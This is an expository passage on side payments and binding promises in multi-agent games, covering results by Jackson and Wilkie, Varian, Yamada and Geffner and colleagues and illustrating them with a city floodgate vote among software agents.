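The first agent now does better by not contributing, whatever the second does. The second agent can see this, so it contributes, because 0.1 is better than nothing. The first agent ends with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

The first agent promises to pay for its own contribution because this offsets the second agent's offer of 2, which would otherwise tempt it to contribute. If it promised 1.1 only for the second agent's contribution, there would be another equilibrium in which the first agent contributes alone and gets 1.

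The earlier economists avoided this difficulty by allowing payments only in proportion to what the other agents did. An offer to match other people's contributions creates different incentives from an offer to match all contributions, even though the two sound almost the same.

### The solo payoff

An agent's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make outcome-contingent promises. When a promise leaves several possible equilibria, the definition counts only the one that is worst for that agent.

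In the public-good game, an agent acting alone would promise to pay the other slightly more than 1 for contributing. If it promises 1.1, the other agent contributes, because it gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing. The first agent doesn't contribute and keeps 2.9. It can get as close to 3 as it likes by lowering the promise towards 1, so its solo payoff is 3. The game is symmetric, so the second agent's solo payoff is also 3.

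For two agents, Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium of the original game survives the promise stage if and only if it gives each agent at least its solo payoff. Suppose an equilibrium gives the first agent less than this. The first agent can promise to return whatever the second agent pays it, and add the promise it would have made alone. The second agent's promises then have no effect, so the first agent gets more than the equilibrium gave it. If an equilibrium gives both agents at least their solo payoffs, neither can gain by promising anything, so they can play it without promises.

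To be stable, an outcome that was not an equilibrium to begin with, such as both agents contributing, must also give each agent at least its solo payoff, though meeting this condition does not always make it stable. In the public-good game, the agents would need 3 each, or 6 in total, but the most they can produce is 4. So no settlement in which each agent makes a definite promise can be stable. In the only equilibria, the agents choose their promises at random, and these equilibria are inefficient.

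A small change to the payoffs reverses the result. Suppose both agents get 3 if they both contribute and 1 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the other agent gets 4. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, and each solo payoff is still 3, but joint contribution now gives each agent that much. Each agent can promise to pay the other 1 if it fails to contribute when the other does. The payment cancels the extra 1 it would gain by not contributing, and neither agent has to pay if both contribute. Whether promises work therefore depends on the size of the gains and losses, not just on how each agent ranks the outcomes.

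Promises can also help agents coordinate. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Without promises, they could get stuck choosing B. The first agent can prevent this by promising to pay the second agent 2 if the second chooses A and the first chooses B. The second agent now does better with A whatever the first chooses, so both choose A and the first agent pays nothing.

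### How promises can destroy a good outcome

In the public-good game, the agents do badly even without promises. Jackson and Wilkie also give a game in which the efficient outcome is stable until the agents can make promises.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

The first agent chooses the row and the second chooses the column. Up and Left together give the largest total, and neither agent would depart from them alone. But the first agent could promise to pay the second 10 if the first plays anything except Middle, and 0.1 if the result is Middle and Centre. The promise of 10 commits the first agent to Middle, and the promise of 0.1 makes Centre the second agent's best reply, so the first agent gets 2.9. The second agent could use the same method to reach Down and Right. Both solo payoffs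 are 3, and their sum is again more than the 4 available. No equilibrium of the original game survives, including the efficient one.

When only one party harms the other, promises work as Coase expected. Suppose a steel mill's output harms a laundry, but the laundry's output doesn't affect the mill. The laundry can promise to pay the mill just enough to get it to cut its output to the efficient level, and the mill has no reason to promise anything in return.

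"Efficient" here means efficient for the agents in the game, so people outside it can benefit when promises fail to produce an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that would like to share a monopoly profit. If they compete on price, promises can support the monopoly price, because each firm can promise to hand over half the monopoly profit if it undercuts the other. If they compete on quantity, with no production costs and a price that falls steadily as output rises, each firm could secure at least 80% of the monopoly profit if it were the only one making promises. Those shares add up to at least 160%, so collusion is not stable, and customers benefit.

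### Why three agents differ from two

With three or more agents, by contrast, Jackson and Wilkie find that every equilibrium in which no agent randomizes survives the promise stage, because agents can make commitments that no single opponent can afford to undo.

The floodgate vote, which the traffic agent blocked, shows how this works. Suppose the traffic agent promises to pay the other two agents 10 credits each if it ever votes in favour. To buy its vote, the flood agent would have to pay 23 credits, 3 to cover the traffic agent's loss and 20 to cover the promised payments. The flood agent would get 10 credits back and gain 7 from closing the gate, so it would end up 6 worse off. The hospital agent would lose even more, so neither would make an offer and the vote would still fail.

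If the flood agent were the only other agent, the commitment would fail. The flood agent would pay 13 credits, get 10 back and gain 7, ending 4 ahead.

The traffic agent has no strong reason to make this promise, but it loses nothing by making it when nobody is offering to pay the agent. The theorem therefore shows only that deadlock can persist.

The result also assumes that agents don't act as a group. Together, the flood and hospital agents would receive all 20 credits back and gain 8 from closing the gate. They could pay the traffic agent 23 and still be 5 ahead. Jackson and Wilkie point out that all but one of the agents can always join forces to undo the remaining agent's promises, which brings back problems like those in the two-agent case.

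The same kind of commitment can support good outcomes. Suppose the two agents in the original public-good game bring in a third party with no stake in the result. Each agent promises to pay a large sum to both the other agent and the third party if it fails to contribute when the other does. The other agent can offer to return its share, but it would have to cover the third party's share with its own money. Joint contribution can then be an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 for each agent. The third party acts like an escrow account that holds a deposit from each side.

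However, the outcome in which neither agent contributes is also still an equilibrium, because it was one in the original game. The agents need some way to settle on the better of the two. They must also trust the third party not to make a secret deal with one of them.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest that two agents could instead sign a contract to split the total payoff equally, whatever they do. In the public-good game, each would then get 2 if both contribute, 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. Contributing becomes each agent's best choice whatever the other does, and neither can gain by adding promises of its own. But the agents must first agree to this contract, and each agent's option of making its own promises if the talks fail may affect the terms it will accept. Other remedies restrict the promises, for example by capping their size or letting agents refuse or cancel them.

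### Promises that cost nothing

A promise can decide the outcome without any money changing hands. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows this with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
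| First goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The efficient outcome is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives a total of 3. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 only if that happens. Swerving while the second driver goes straight would then leave the first driver with −19, worse than the −10 it would get from a crash. The first driver therefore goes straight whatever the second does, so the second swerves and gets 0. The first driver gets its favourite outcome without having to pay the 20, but the total falls to 2.

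The promise is a form of domination, although it looks generous. It must exceed 11 to work, because only then is swerving worse than a crash for the first driver. A smaller promise would leave the efficient outcome stable.

The second driver can use the same trick by promising to pay the first more than 10 if the second swerves while the first goes straight. Suppose both drivers promise 20 at the same time. Each would now rather crash than be the only one to swerve, and each still prefers to go straight if the other swerves, so both go straight and lose 10. A driver that foresaw the other's promise would not make its own, so the pair of promises is not an equilibrium of the whole two-stage game, but it is still a danger for agents that commit simultaneously. Each driver's solo payoff is 2 and the best total is 3, so by Jackson and Wilkie's test, no definite settlement is stable here either.

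An outsider can prevent this kind of conflict by promising payments that it never has to make. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an interested party that can't change the rules of a game or force anyone to act, but can credibly promise payments to the players. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from using the fast provider alone and 4 from using the slow one alone, and sharing a provider halves these payoffs.

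The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and promises the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Each agent then does better by choosing the provider named in its own promise, whatever the other does. The first chooses the fast provider and the second chooses the slow one, so the outsider pays nothing.

The letter *k* stands for the amount that the outsider actually has to pay. To find the lowest possible *k* for a target outcome *z*, take the most that each agent could gain by departing from *z* while the others stick to it, and add these amounts together:

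*k*(*z*) = the sum over all agents *i* of the largest value of *Uᵢ*(*xᵢ*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *Uᵢ*(*z*).

Here *xᵢ* is any action agent *i* could take, and *z*₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions in the target outcome. In the public-good game, each agent could gain 2 by not contributing, so an outsider would have to pay 4 to make both contribute. The formula gives 3 credits for a unanimous vote to close the floodgate, which equals the traffic agent's loss.

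The price is zero exactly when the target is already a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can then gain by departing from it alone. In the Chicken example, the first driver could select its favourite outcome for free because that outcome was already an equilibrium. A promise can therefore be a cheap way to choose between several stable outcomes, but whoever makes the promise chooses the outcome. A city might choose the one that is best overall, while an agent with a stake in the result will choose the one that is best for itself.

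The method works only if the promise is credible. In Chicken, the second driver must believe that the first would pay 20. A promise of this kind costs nothing when it succeeds, so an agent with an empty account could make it as easily as a rich one, unless the system requires a deposit or checks that the agent can pay.

*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies Monderer and Tennenholtz's method to self-driving transport services and public transit. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies a game in which one agent has information and another acts on it. In one of its constructions, both agents promise to destroy some of their own payoff if the second agent deviates from a prescribed action, so that both prefer that action.

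### Agents that put a goal above any cost

All these results assume that enough credits can make up for any loss. In *Endogenous games with goals*, Turrini (2016) studies agents for which this is not true. Each agent has a goal, and it prefers any outcome that achieves the goal to any outcome that does not, whatever the cost. It compares costs only between outcomes that both achieve the goal or both miss it. A robot might work this way if its programmer tells it to finish a task however much energy that takes, and then to save energy where it can.

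In Turrini's example, two robots named Ann and Bob can lift and move a heavy block only by working together. Ann's goal is to have the block moved to the left, and Bob's is only to try to lift it. Trying to lift the block takes 5 units of energy for Ann and 10 for Bob, and trying to move it takes another 3 for Ann and another 10 for Bob. Without promises, Bob tries to lift the block and then stops because he has achieved his goal. Ann expects this, so she does nothing.

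If the robots can transfer energy, Ann can promise Bob 10 units for moving the block. This exactly covers the extra energy he would spend, so moving the block is as good for him as stopping, and in equilibrium he moves it. Both achieve their goals, with Ann spending 18 units in total and Bob 10.

Ann would have promised as much as 1,000 units of energy if Bob had needed that much to move the block, as long as she had them. But no amount of energy could persuade Bob to give up trying to lift the block. Payments can therefore buy help from such an agent only when the help doesn't conflict with its goal. If the traffic agent's goal were to keep a certain road open, and closing the floodgate would cut off that road, the flood agent could not buy its consent at any price. Like Ann, a flood agent whose goal was to prevent flooding might hand over all its credits for a small amount of help.

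Goals also change the results about promises. Turrini shows that Jackson and Wilkie's test still works with two agents, so an equilibrium survives only if each agent gets at least its solo payoff. With three or more agents, goals can make equilibria fail that would otherwise survive. In the floodgate vote, the traffic agent's commitment worked because the flood agent would have lost 6 credits by buying its vote. A flood agent that put flood prevention above any cost would accept that loss if it had enough credits.

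A goal can therefore break a deadlock, but the outcome may then depend on which goal-driven agent has the most to spend. The other agents at least receive compensation, unlike the second driver in Chicken. Turrini also shows that an outside authority can use taxes to stabilise some outcomes that the agents don't have the resources to support on their own.

How a designer scores goals can create another problem. In some earlier models, the value of achieving a goal increases as the agent's worst alternative becomes worse. An agent can then raise its score by promising to give money away in outcomes that miss its goal, because this makes its worst alternative worse. Turrini constructs a case with three agents in which one outcome achieves everyone's goal and each agent's action is its best choice whatever the others do. Even this outcome is unstable, because some agent always has a reason to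 change its promises. Turrini's main model avoids the problem by scoring goals differently.

### Computing the best promise

To benefit from promises, an agent must first work out which ones to make. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study how hard this is. In their basic model, one agent, the leader, announces how it will act and what it will pay, and the others then respond. The leader can also commit to choosing its action at random with stated probabilities.

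In their opening example, the leader chooses the column and its payoff comes first.

| Follower's choice | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom and the follower plays Middle, for payoffs of 0 and 2. But the leader can commit to playing Top a third of the time and promise to pay the follower 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left. All three choices are then worth 2/3 to the follower on average, and a slightly larger promise would make it strictly prefer Left. The leader needs both commitments, because the threat of Top makes Middle less attractive and the payment makes Left better than Right. If the follower plays Left, the leader gains 1/3 on average, the follower loses 4/3, and the total falls from 2 to 1.

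The leader's best commitment is easy to find when there are two agents and their payoffs are known. If the leader doesn't randomise, it can calculate the smallest payment that would make the follower choose each outcome. This payment is the follower's highest payoff from any reply to the leader's action, minus its payoff from the reply the leader wants. The leader then picks the outcome that leaves it with the most after paying. If the leader can randomise, standard optimisation methods solve the problem efficiently.

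The calculation can become much harder with a third agent. If only the leader makes commitments and the two followers then act simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It becomes easy again, for any number of followers, if the leader can also send each one a private recommendation. If the leader doesn't know the follower's preferences, the problem is hard even with a single follower, under standard assumptions about computation, because the leader must find one set of payments that works well across the types of follower it might face.

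Three agents can also make commitments in turn. If they commit to definite actions, the leader can find its best commitment efficiently. In the solution, the leader promises the third agent an enormous payment for taking the action that hurts the second agent most, payable only if the second agent disobeys the leader. This promise works as a threat that makes the second agent obey, so the leader never has to pay.

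## Limits on promises that restore efficient settlements

The harmful promises in the last section required four conditions. An agent could attach a payment to any outcome, including one that depended on its own action. The recipient could not refuse the payment, nobody could cancel a promise after seeing it, and a promise could be any size. Economists and computer scientists have proposed rules that remove each of these conditions. All of the rules can make an efficient settlement stable, but they rely on different assumptions about what the agents know and what a platform can enforce.

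### Prices that another agent sets

The oldest of these rules restricts the form of a promise. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) describes a "compensation mechanism" in which agents can only name prices for one another's actions, and no agent sets the price it pays or receives.

Suppose the flood agent controls the floodgate and can lower it by up to 12 steps. Lowering it by *x* steps is worth 12*x* − *x*²/2 credits to the flood agent and costs the traffic agent *x*²/2 credits. Left to itself, the flood agent lowers the gate all 12 steps. It gains 72 credits and the traffic agent loses 72, so the total gain is zero. The efficient choice is 6 steps, which gives the largest total gain, 36 credits.

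The mechanism has two stages:

1. The flood agent announces a price *p* that the traffic agent will receive for each step. At the same time, the traffic agent announces a price *q* that the flood agent must pay for each step.
2. The flood agent chooses *x*. It pays *qx* plus a penalty of (*p* − *q*)², and the traffic agent receives *px*.

We can find the result by working backwards. The flood agent lowers the gate until the next step is worth only *q* to it, which happens at *x* = 12 − *q*, so the traffic agent can get any gate position by choosing *q*. The traffic agent's payoff, *px* − *x*²/2, is largest when *x* = *p*, so it sets *q* = 12 − *p*. The flood agent's announcement of *p* affects its own payoff only through the penalty, so it sets *p* = *q*. Both conditions hold only when both prices are 6. The gate then goes down 6 steps, the flood agent pays 36 credits, and each agent ends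 18 ahead.

Exaggeration fails because it changes what the other agent does. If the traffic agent demanded 10 credits per step, the flood agent would lower the gate by only 2 steps, and the traffic agent would end up 10 credits ahead instead of 18. If the flood agent announced a price of 2 to save money, it would still pay 6 per step and also owe a penalty of 16.

This result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means each agent's plan is its best choice at every stage, even after an unexpected move. The game has many other Nash equilibria, but they depend on an agent failing to use its influence over the other's choice.

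The traffic agent receives compensation although it has no veto, so the mechanism deals with domination as well as inefficiency. However, somebody has to impose it, because the flood agent would not volunteer to end with 18 credits when it could take 72 by ignoring the traffic agent. Varian shows that nobody ends up worse off than at the starting point, but the starting point in this example is a gate that stays open.

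The city may also have to supply money when the prices differ. If the flood agent announces 8 and the traffic agent announces 4, the gate goes down 8 steps. The city pays out 64 credits and collects only 48, including the penalty, so the two agents could profit by agreeing on these prices in advance. Varian suggests a penalty proportional to the gap between the prices. A rate of 12 credits would be enough here, because the gate has only 12 steps. With three or more agents, the mechanism can also pass any surplus or shortfall to agents whose choices did not cause it, so that the budget always balances.

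Varian's mechanism assumes that the agents know the costs and benefits they impose on each other, but he adds that less informed agents can reach the same prices by trial and error. The flood agent copies the traffic agent's last price, and the traffic agent moves its own price in whichever direction would have left it better off. If its adjustments are small enough, both prices settle at 6. This assumes that both agents follow the procedure, but a traffic agent that understood how the flood agent copies prices might try to steer the flood agent's price.

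### Tests with people

A simpler version works for some prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent names an amount that it will pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose. Suppose that two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the other agent gets 5. If each has promised to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating, the payoffs become:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
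|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| First defects | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

The payments have turned the dilemma into a coordination problem, because each agent now does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, but still does best by defecting otherwise.

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested this kind of mechanism in a laboratory. Subjects first played a prisoner's dilemma without payments, and later with the option of paying the other player to cooperate. The theory predicts that they will reach the efficient outcome. The paper reports "an encouraging level of support for the mechanism", along with some evidence that tastes for cooperation and equity influenced the results. This is more guarded than Varian's account of an earlier test, in which subjects converged quickly on the predicted outcome.

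Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) used the same two stages in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. Players simultaneously chose binding amounts to pay for the other's cooperation, saw both amounts, and then played. In the asymmetric games tested, any pair of payments that could support cooperation in theory also left mutual defection as an equilibrium, as in the table above. Players who made suitable offers therefore still had to trust each other to cooperate. In both experiments, subjects played many rounds with changing partners, and mutual cooperation could last when they had committed to suitable payments.

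Bracht later tested the compensation mechanism in a simpler game, and the results were again encouraging. In the earlier experiments, a player's best choice depended on a guess about the other player, which made it hard to tell whether the mechanism or a bad guess caused a failure.

The restricted form offers less protection in the public-good game from the last section, where each agent gets 2 if both contribute. It stops the first agent from paying for its own contribution, so offering 1.1 for the second agent's contribution may leave the first agent with either 2.9 or only 1. A confident agent might still attempt the manipulation, even though it is now a gamble.

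### The right to refuse a payment

In *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, Yamada (2003) questions the assumption that recipients must accept whatever others promise them. In his model, each agent announces which payments it will make and which it will accept, and a promise counts only if the recipient accepts it.

Refusing payments protects outcomes that are already stable. If every agent promises nothing and refuses all payments, no single agent can change the game by making a promise. In Chicken, for example, the first driver's promise to pay 20 credits if it alone swerved would have no effect if the second driver had already refused all payments.

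Reaching a new outcome is harder. Yamada shows this with the same public-good game, in which an agent gets 4 if it withholds its contribution while the other contributes. Suppose a set of promises leads both agents to contribute and gives each 2. The first agent must then owe the second at least 2 if it withholds, and the second must have agreed to accept payments in that case. The first agent can exploit this agreement by reducing its promise to 1.5 and refusing all payments from the second. Withholding is now its best choice whatever the second agent does. The second agent still contributes, because it gets 0.5 if it does and nothing otherwise, and the first agent ends with 2.5 instead of 2.

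The remedy is to make acceptance depend on what the others have promised. Each agent promises to pay 2 if it withholds while the other contributes, and accepts the other's promise only if the two promises are identical. If the first agent offers 1.5, the second agent's acceptance lapses and the first ends with at most 1. With more than two agents, Yamada's construction also makes each promise depend on everyone accepting all the other promises. Changing one promise then cancels them all, and the agents return to an equilibrium of the original game. The method still works if no agent may promise more than it would have in the outcome where the payment is due, provided that the settlement leaves every agent with at least zero.

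The drawback is that each agent must know in advance exactly which promises to accept, so the agents must already have settled on the deal. The rule also doesn't favour good deals. In the general version, the agents could equally well support an arrangement in which only one agent contributes and they share a total of 3 instead of 4.

People also refuse payments that, in theory, they should accept. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes an experiment in which one player could make a binding offer to settle a dispute before it became a costly conflict. The model predicts lopsided offers that the other player always accepts. Binding offers reduced conflict, and proposers were more generous than predicted, but 30% of responders still turned the offers down. A right to refuse can therefore block mutually beneficial deals as well as manipulative ones.

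### Taking turns to make offers

The order of promises matters, as does the right to refuse them. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players take turns making binding offers before they play. The paper finds that this allows more efficiency "of a certain type" than the simultaneous promises that Jackson and Wilkie studied.

In Chicken, a chance to reply could help. After the first driver promises 20 credits, the second can promise to return them, which cancels the effect. The second driver can then promise to pay the first more than 10 credits if the second swerves while the first goes straight, which commits the second to going straight. The first driver then swerves, which is the efficient outcome. But if the first driver had the last turn, it could cancel the second driver's promise and restore its own. With a fixed number of turns in this game, the last driver to make a promise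 gets the outcome it prefers, so the result is efficient only if that driver prefers the efficient outcome.

### Letting any agent void the promises

Under a rollback rule, agents can promise whatever they like, but they vote on the promises after seeing them all. If any agent votes no, all the promises lapse and the agents play the original game. Geffner and colleagues use this rule as a benchmark and illustrate it with the following game.

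| | Second plays A | Second plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| First plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The second agent does better with A whatever the first does, so both play A and get nothing. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7, and a payment between 3 and 10 from the first agent to the second would leave both better off.

With unlimited promises, the first agent doesn't need to pay as much. It can commit itself to B by promising a large sum if it plays A, and promise 1.1 if both play B. The second agent now gets −1.9 from B and −2 from A, so it plays B. The first agent ends with 8.9, and the second would have been better off if nobody could make promises.

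Under rollback, the second agent would vote to void these promises and return to zero. The agents can still reach a fair deal. Suppose the first agent promises to pay 6 if both play B. Both agents approve the promise and play B, which gives them 4 and 3. If the first agent promises anything else, both vote to void it and play A. Neither can gain by departing from this plan, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium. With any number of agents, the same method can reach any efficient division of the total that leaves every agent better off than in some equilibrium of the original game.

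Varian proposed a similar final stage for the compensation mechanism, in which the agents compare the result with their starting positions and implement it only if everyone agrees. His aim was to protect agents from other agents' mistakes.

Geffner and colleagues consider rollback unrealistic in most settings because it lets one party cancel another's binding contract. This objection is weaker for software agents that negotiate through a shared platform, since the platform could keep all promises provisional until the vote. A larger problem is that rollback gives every agent a veto over the whole deal. An agent could reject a payment of 6 in the hope of getting 8. If both agents expect a rejection, voting to reject is also an equilibrium.

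### Capped promises in rounds

The main proposal by Geffner and colleagues needs no power to cancel promises. Agents can make only small promises in each round, and every promise stays binding. The protocol has four steps:

1. Each agent announces how much it will pay in each possible outcome. It can promise credits to other agents or promise to destroy them, which Geffner and colleagues call burning money. Its promises for any one outcome cannot exceed a cap, *δ*, in each round.
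2. Everyone sees the promises, which change the payoffs of the game.
3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round. They return to the first step only if all of them agree.
4. Once any agent votes to stop, the agents choose their actions. They then carry out every promise that applies to the resulting outcome.

In the game above, a cap of 1 allows the same deal as rollback. In each of six rounds, the first agent promises to pay the second 1 more credit if both play B. The other three outcomes do not change.

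| Rounds completed | First agent's payoff if both play B | Second agent's payoff if both play B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The agents then stop and play B, for payoffs of 4 and 3. (One sentence in the paper gives the first agent's payoff as 1, but the paper's table shows 4.) If either agent departs from the plan at any point, both vote to stop and play A, which gives them nothing.

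This threat works because one round of promises cannot remove the fallback, in which both agents play A. An agent that switches to B alone gets −2 instead of 0. If an agent tried to break this equilibrium by promising to burn 1 credit when both play A, its payoff there would fall to −1, which is still better than −2. It could also promise the other agent 1 credit for switching, but the other agent would still lose 1. Both playing A therefore remains an equilibrium after any such move, and the other agent can end the promises before a second move.

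With a cap of 3, the plan would fail. The first agent could promise to burn 2.1 credits if both play A and to pay the second agent 1.1 if both play B. B would then be the first agent's best choice whatever the second did, so the second would also play B, leaving the first with 8.9 and the second with −1.9. The cap has to be smaller than what an agent would lose by being the only one to leave the fallback, which is 2 in this game.

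Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up weapons gradually because a large one-sided cut would invite attack.

The threat is less convincing in the later rounds. After four rounds, playing B would give the agents 6 and 1 credits. If the first agent stopped there, the plan would require both to play A and get nothing, although both would now prefer B. Playing A is still an equilibrium, since neither agent would gain by switching alone. But if the agents could talk after the vote, the first might persuade the second to play B and accept 1 credit. The theory rules this out only by assuming that both agents expect the punishment to happen.

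### How burned payments protect the fallback

Letting agents destroy credits can be useful because a promise to do so can make an action unattractive without rewarding anyone else. This matters in the public-good game.

To make joint contribution stable, each agent must give up the extra 2 it could get by withholding while the other contributes. With a cap of 0.5, each agent promises in every round to burn another 0.5 credits if it does this. After four rounds, the game looks like this:

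| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| First does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can now gain by withholding when the other contributes, so joint contribution is an equilibrium. Both agents contribute, and nobody burns anything.

Suppose the agents instead promised these amounts to each other. Each round would then raise a lone contributor's payoff by 0.5. After three rounds, a lone contributor would get 0.5, more than the 0 it would get if neither agent contributed. The fallback would no longer be an equilibrium, so the agents could not use it to punish a deviation in the fourth round. With burned payments, a lone contributor always gets −1, so the fallback remains an equilibrium.

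The cap also prevents the manipulation that ruined this game under unlimited promises. The manipulation required an agent to promise more than 1, but under the cap an agent can promise only 0.5 in one round, and the other agent can end the process before the first agent promises more.

Geffner and colleagues prove that burning alone is enough whenever some outcome of the original game is strictly better for every agent than an existing equilibrium. The protocol can reach that outcome with any cap below a certain size. Many conflicts, including the original floodgate case, have no such outcome, so the agents need to pay each other as well.

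### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem applies to any game with finitely many agents and actions that has a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. Let *uᵢ* be agent *i*'s payoff in that equilibrium. For any payoffs *x*₁, …, *xₙ* that add up to the largest possible total, with *xᵢ* greater than *uᵢ* for every agent, there is a cap above zero for which the protocol has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives each agent exactly *xᵢ*.

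In the proof, the agents first promise transfers in small steps until the efficient outcome would give each its chosen share. They then use burned payments to make that outcome an equilibrium. After every step, there must still be a fallback that is worse for each agent than the deal.

The non-degeneracy condition ensures that small changes in payoffs cannot destroy the original equilibrium. First, every action an agent does not use must be strictly worse for it than the actions it does use. Second, if the agents randomize, exactly one set of probabilities must make each agent indifferent among the actions it uses, and a small change in payoffs must shift those probabilities only slightly. When no agent randomizes, the condition means that each would lose by switching alone. Geffner and colleagues say that the vast majority of equilibria meet the condition.

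In the floodgate vote, however, the flood agent loses nothing by switching its vote when the traffic agent votes against closing the gate, because it gets 0 either way. Unanimity rules tend to produce such ties, since one veto makes all the other votes irrelevant.

A small charge could fix this. Suppose the city charges 0.1 credits for every yes vote when the motion fails. If all three agents vote no, any agent that switched to yes alone would lose 0.1, so the theorem applies. The cap would have to be below 0.1, perhaps 0.08. The flood agent could then promise the traffic agent 4 credits over 50 rounds for a unanimous yes, which would lead to the same gains of 3, 1 and 1 as before.

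The general constructions need a number of rounds on the order of

*n* × *U* × *A* / *δ*,

where *n* is the number of agents, *U* is the largest payoff in the original game and *A* is the largest number of actions available to any agent. Halving the cap therefore doubles this bound. Fifty rounds, or even thousands, may be manageable for software that exchanges messages quickly.

Choosing the cap is harder, because the theorem proves that a suitable cap exists but gives no practical formula for it. Geffner and colleagues say that a figure derived from their proof would be complicated and probably much smaller than necessary. Setting the cap too high may remove the fallback, and setting it too low will require many more rounds. The agents must also be able to compute a new punishment equilibrium after a deviation, which involves solving a system of polynomial equations if that equilibrium is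 random.

### When one move destroys the fallback

Geffner and colleagues give a game that shows why the condition matters.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| First plays B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| First plays C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both agents playing A is an equilibrium, and both playing C would raise each agent's payoff from 5 to 6. But the equilibrium is degenerate, because either agent could switch from A to B without lowering its payoff.

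The first agent can exploit this tie in a single round, however small the cap. It promises to burn *δ* if both play A, and to pay the second agent *δ* if the first plays A and the second plays B. The first agent now does strictly better with B than with A whatever the second does. The second agent can prevent this only if, in the same round, it happens to promise the first agent *δ* for both playing A. But then the second agent's own best choice is B, because it would pay *δ* if both played A and receive *δ* by switching.

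In either case, both agents play B once the first agent stops the process. The first gets 9, and the second gets 2 instead of the 5 it had before anyone could make promises, so capped promises have led to the kind of domination they were meant to prevent. The total is 11, compared with 12 if both had played C.

The example depends on the tie. If each agent got 5.5 when both played A, each would lose 0.5 by switching to B. With a cap below 0.25, the agents could gradually burn their payoffs in every outcome except joint A and joint C, until joint C became an equilibrium. If either departed from this plan, both would return to playing A.

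### What remains after the promises are safe

The theorem shows that an efficient settlement can be stable, but not that agents will reach it. In the game where six rounds led to payoffs of 4 and 3, it is also an equilibrium for the agents to promise nothing, stop after the first round and play A. If the second agent expects the first to play A, it has no reason to do anything else, and no promise within one round's cap can change this.

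Geffner and colleagues acknowledge the gap and offer several reasons for optimism. Their proofs give explicit procedures, so agents do not have to discover them. Any agent can stop the process after one capped round, so a bad new equilibrium cannot be much worse than the original ones. They also cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned. They accept that none of this guarantees the agents will converge on a good settlement.

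The choice of shares causes more trouble, because in the same game the protocol can support a division of 4 and 3, 6.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 6.9. Each agent would prefer a different one, and agents that expect different divisions will treat each other's promises as deviations and end the process. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as dividing the gain equally or in proportion to what the agents would get without a deal. This would work only if every agent accepted the same default.

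The theorem also assumes that every agent knows all the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues leave private information as an open problem because their method requires the agents to know exactly when the fallback is still an equilibrium. If only the traffic agent knows how much it loses by closing the gate, the others cannot tell how many rounds of promises it needs, and it has a reason to prolong the process after they have covered its loss.

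Finally, the cap must apply to owners as well as individual agents. In the floodgate vote with a charge of 0.1, a cap of 0.08 protects the fallback against any one agent. But an owner with two agents could have them promise a third agent a total of 0.16 to switch its vote to yes. This exceeds the charge, so the third agent would switch and the fallback would no longer be stable.

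## Compensation owed for later

Agents without credits can still compensate each other if they will meet again. The traffic agent might agree to close the floodgate today in return for first use of the city's repair crew after the storm. But it would bear its loss at once and have only a promise of compensation.

### What an obligation must specify

The goal trade proposal records promises like this in an obligation ledger, which lists what each agent owes the others. *Multi-Agent Goal Negotiation and the Economy of Meaning* advises keeping such deals "simple and bounded", but its sample entry gives no amount for the help. A usable entry needs at least four terms.

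| Term | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Creditor | The traffic agent | Two agents may claim the same help |
| Trigger | Repairs begin on flooded roads | The debtor can keep saying that the time has not come |
| Size | First use of the crew for 12 hours | Nobody can tell when the debtor has paid |
| Expiry | 30 April | Old debts pile up |

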